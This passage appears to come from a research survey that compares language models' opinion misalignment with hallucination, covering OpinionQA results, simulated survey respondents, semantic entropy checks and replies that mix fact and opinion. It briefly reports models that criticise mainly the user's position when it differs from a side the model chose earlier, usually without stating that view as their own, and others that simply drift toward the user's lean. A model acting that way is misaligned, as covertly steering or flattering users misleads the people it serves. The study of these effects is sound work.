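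The post-trained models were generally better at a different task, stating what percentage of the public would choose each option. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no base version for comparison, did best, with a distance of 0.27. A model can therefore estimate roughly how the public is divided and still give nearly the same answer each time someone asks for an opinion.

Describing an individual in the prompt does not solve this for current models either. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answer as 256 different Americans. The table compares the share of the model's answers that chose the first of two positions with Pew's results.

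| Topic | Simulated Americans | Pew respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental regulation | 100% | 61% |
| Energy priority | 98% | 68% |
| Abortion | 97% | 61% |
| Size of government | 80% | 49% |
| Energy strategy | 0% | 31% |

The average gap was 33 percentage points, compared with 28 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. In a larger test with 640 simulated Koreans and eight policy questions, six models' results differed from national surveys by 23 to 31 points. When the surveys showed one group favoring a position more than another, GPT-6 Sol matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

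Removing the personal descriptions increased GPT-6 Sol's gap in Korea from 31 to 41 points. That comparison exaggerates the change. Without a description, only the order of the options varied between prompts, and the researchers used a temperature of 0, so a model would tend to give the same answer each time. But sampling at temperature 1 left the gap for the simulated Koreans at 31 points.

Models can also differ from the public by being too moderate. In a November 2026 study, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, 43% of survey respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. GPT-5.4-mini predicted 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 14% and Gemini 3 Flash predicted 28%. GPT-5.4-mini put 86% of respondents in the middle category.

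OpinionQA covers only the United States. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' answers were closer to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. Asking in a local language brought the answers closer to those of its speakers in over 82% of 240 cases.

### Whether multiple-choice answers measure opinions

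*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) cites evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to option letters depend on the options' labels and order as well as their content. Santurkar and colleagues had checked for this by shuffling the options and rewording the prompt, and found that the scores changed slightly but the ranking of the models did not. Grief-Albert and colleagues also report that letter probabilities supported the main findings from their free-text answers. Letter probabilities therefore seem more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how far any one model's opinions are from the public's.

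A fixed list of options also removes replies that a chatbot might normally give. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) argues that such lists suppress neutral answers and refusals, and that adding a middle option does not solve this because people choose it for different reasons. In the OpinionQA tests, some models refused only 1–2% of the time, although their training had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

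Researchers disagree about whether multiple choice makes models look more opinionated or less. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, describes one study in which correcting for the order and labels of the options left answers close to random, and another in which models matched particular cultures more strongly without fixed options. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that the choice of method could make a model look more or less similar to people than it was. A model can also match people's average answer to each question but fail to reproduce how their answers to different questions correlate.

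Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would hold in ordinary conversation. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) compared models' forced choices with their responses in conversation, using six models and 220 contested questions. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, a user leaned toward one side and asked for help thinking the question through.

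On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly moved toward the side the user leaned to, while Grok 4.6 moved toward the side it had chosen earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. The two behaved almost identically in conversation, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A multiple-choice test would therefore show a difference between them that users would seldom see.

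The side a model chose could still affect its replies. Across all topics, 46% of replies criticized only the user's position when the user disagreed with the model's choice, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model did not state a view as its own. These figures measure how models influence a user, not how far they are from the public. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Röttger and colleagues that found similar political leanings in models from different developers. This is compatible with the results here because models that lean the same way can differ in how much the lean affects their advice.

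### How the two problems compare

| | Hallucination | Opinion misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester compares the answer with | The world, or a supplied document | The survey answers of a chosen group |
| Whether a correct answer exists | Yes, though nobody may be able to find it | No, although the group's distribution is a matter of fact |
| What the tester judges | One claim | A distribution of answers |
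| Likely causes | Rare facts, scoring that rewards guessing, half-familiar names, misleading prompts | The writers of the training text, the raters, and training that concentrates answers on one option |
| Possible remedies | Looking up facts, abstaining, expressing doubt | Describing several views, answering for a stated group, disclosing a lean |

A wrong date of birth is wrong regardless of who asks, but a model's opinion alignment depends on the group it is compared with. The same answers from text-davinci-003 had an alignment of 0.719 with Democrats and 0.680 with Republicans. No model can match both parties on an issue that divides them. Matching a group may also be undesirable, for example if its members hold racist views. For these reasons, Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a way to examine models, not as a score for developers to maximize.

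One invented date is enough for a hallucination, but the misalignment OpinionQA measures shows up only in the probabilities behind a reply or across many replies. If a chatbot says once that easy access to guns contributes "a fair amount" to violence, its answer matches that of many people, so that single reply cannot be misaligned.

Hallucination and opinion misalignment may share a cause. Post-training can make a model repeat one wrong answer to a factual question with near certainty, and it also narrowed the range of opinions in the tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues. The post-trained models' free-text answers shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs as the base models' answers, and raising the temperature did not restore the variety. Narrowing harms factual answers only if the model settles on a wrong one, whereas narrowing opinions always removes views that some people hold.

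Hallucination and opinion misalignment differ more clearly in their remedies. Consulting a document can correct a false date but can't settle whether governments should cancel student debt. A chatbot can also avoid giving a false date by declining to answer, but Santurkar and colleagues argue that refusing to answer an opinion question still conveys an opinion.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to represent differing views, distinguishes covering a range of defensible views, the aim of what researchers call Overton pluralism, from answering as a stated group would. Someone must decide which views are defensible, and according to the survey, the result depends on who decides. Covering a range of views also differs from representing them in proportion to public support. A reply that gives equal space to four views covers them all, but may leave a reader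 thinking that a view held by 10% of people is as common as one held by 40%.

More varied answers can raise alignment scores by themselves. *PersonalLLM* simulated users by combining ten reward models, programs that score answers, in different proportions. These simulated users scored 0.839 for alignment with the US public, higher than any model in the 2023 study. But evenly spread answers can also score well, so this result is weak evidence that the simulated users share people's reasons for their views.

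### Why a consistency check fails in both directions

A consistency check such as semantic entropy uses disagreement among repeated answers as a warning sign. When applied to opinions, it can flag an answer that contains nothing false and pass one that misrepresents the public. The table shows the check applied to the gun answer and the Biden answer, with an assumed 55% public approval of Biden and the cut-off of 0.5 from the earlier bridge example.

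| | Model's answers | Entropy | Result of the check | Alignment with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 55% "a great deal", 45% "a fair amount" | 0.69 | Flagged | 0.82 |
| Biden | 99% approve, 1% disapprove | 0.06 | Passed | 0.56 |

The divided gun answer contains no error, since people hold both views. The Biden answer also contains no false statement, but it would be badly misleading as a picture of public opinion. Someone who asked the question ten times would have about a 90% chance of getting "approve" every time.

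A model that matched the public perfectly would do even worse on the check. With the invented split on guns, its entropy would be 1.28, almost twice that of text-davinci-003. Training a model to lower its entropy on such questions would therefore move its answers away from the public's.

These failures have the same origin as the method's failures on factual questions. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticizes semantic entropy for mistaking a variety of valid answers for uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* measured this effect with a score on which random ranking gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. On questions with several right answers, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and the score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. The method can also miss errors when answers are consistent. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the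 answers that a model repeated every time were wrong. A source can show which consistent answers are wrong on factual questions, but opinions can only be compared with a survey.

A probe can detect which side a model favors, but it needs different labels from a truth probe. Pradhan and colleagues labeled each prompt by whether the user leaned toward the side the model had chosen. On public policy questions, their probe identified Ministral's side with 88% accuracy, against a 53% baseline, even though the model's replies almost always agreed with the user. The probe could not show whether that side was right or how many people held the same view.

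### Answers that mix fact and opinion

Many replies contain both kinds of statement, so it helps to separate them before checking. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reply | What a source can settle | What no source can settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Only 5% of Americans have a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety." | The percentage, the date and the wording of the question | How much confidence people ought to have |
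| "As the engineer Clara Voss wrote, 'A bridge should be beautiful before it is cheap.'" | Whether Voss wrote this, and in what context | Whether beauty should come before cost |
| "Economists agree that governments should cancel student debt." | Whether economists agree, and what cancellation would cost | Whether the benefits justify the cost |

The first reply makes a factual claim about opinions. GPT-5.4-mini's predicted answers put 5% of respondents in this category, but the survey found 43%. As a prediction, the 5% is misaligned. If a chatbot stated it as a poll result, it would be a hallucination, and anyone could correct it by finding the poll.

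If no poll exists, asking a model how the public splits on a question works better than having it imitate respondents one at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two approaches in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using GPT-4o-mini, 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking for the split came closer to the real survey in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

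But the result is still an estimate. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which used OpinionQA questions among others, found that GPT-4's estimates put about 20% of responses in the wrong option, compared with 25% for people who guessed. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured 14% for Claude Opus 4.6 in their test.

Simulating more respondents narrows a poll's margin of error but does not reduce bias, so a narrow margin does not make a simulated poll more reliable. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026), GPT-4o's simulated respondents overstated approval of a president among members of the president's party and understated it among opponents. Because of this bias, the intervals around the model's estimates never contained the real figures.

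In the second reply, a reader can check whether the quotation is real, but not whether the view is correct. If Voss never wrote the sentence, the quotation is a hallucination, even if many engineers would agree with it. A made-up quotation doesn't support the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong either. A genuine quotation would show only that Voss held the view.

News organizations separate these faults when they test chatbots. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union [EBU] and BBC, 2025) assesses the accuracy of direct quotes separately from whether a reply distinguishes opinion from fact. Journalists examined more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20% (EBU, 2025). An answer can fail on sourcing even when its facts are right, for example by crediting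 a view to someone who doesn't hold it.

The third reply presents a disputed question as settled. Whether economists agree is a factual question that a survey could answer, and evidence can also help establish what canceling the debt would cost. But whether governments should cancel it depends partly on what one thinks is fair to people who have already repaid their loans. A claim checker that ignores opinions would check the claim of agreement but not the recommendation, so it could mark the reply as accurate if most economists did agree.

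A chatbot can also write "Governments should cancel student debt" without saying that it agrees. Pradhan and colleagues found that Grok 4.6 gave a verdict in nearly every reply but seldom presented it as its own opinion. Such a reply may contain no factual error, and the reader can then only ask for the strongest case on the other side. All six models in the study could argue either side at close to full strength when asked.

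The opposite mistake is to present a settled fact as a matter of opinion. If a chatbot writes that some people think the Earth is flat and others think it is round, a claim-by-claim check would pass the sentence because both parts are true. But the sentence wrongly suggests that the evidence is divided, and a checker would have to write out that suggestion as a separate claim to catch the error.
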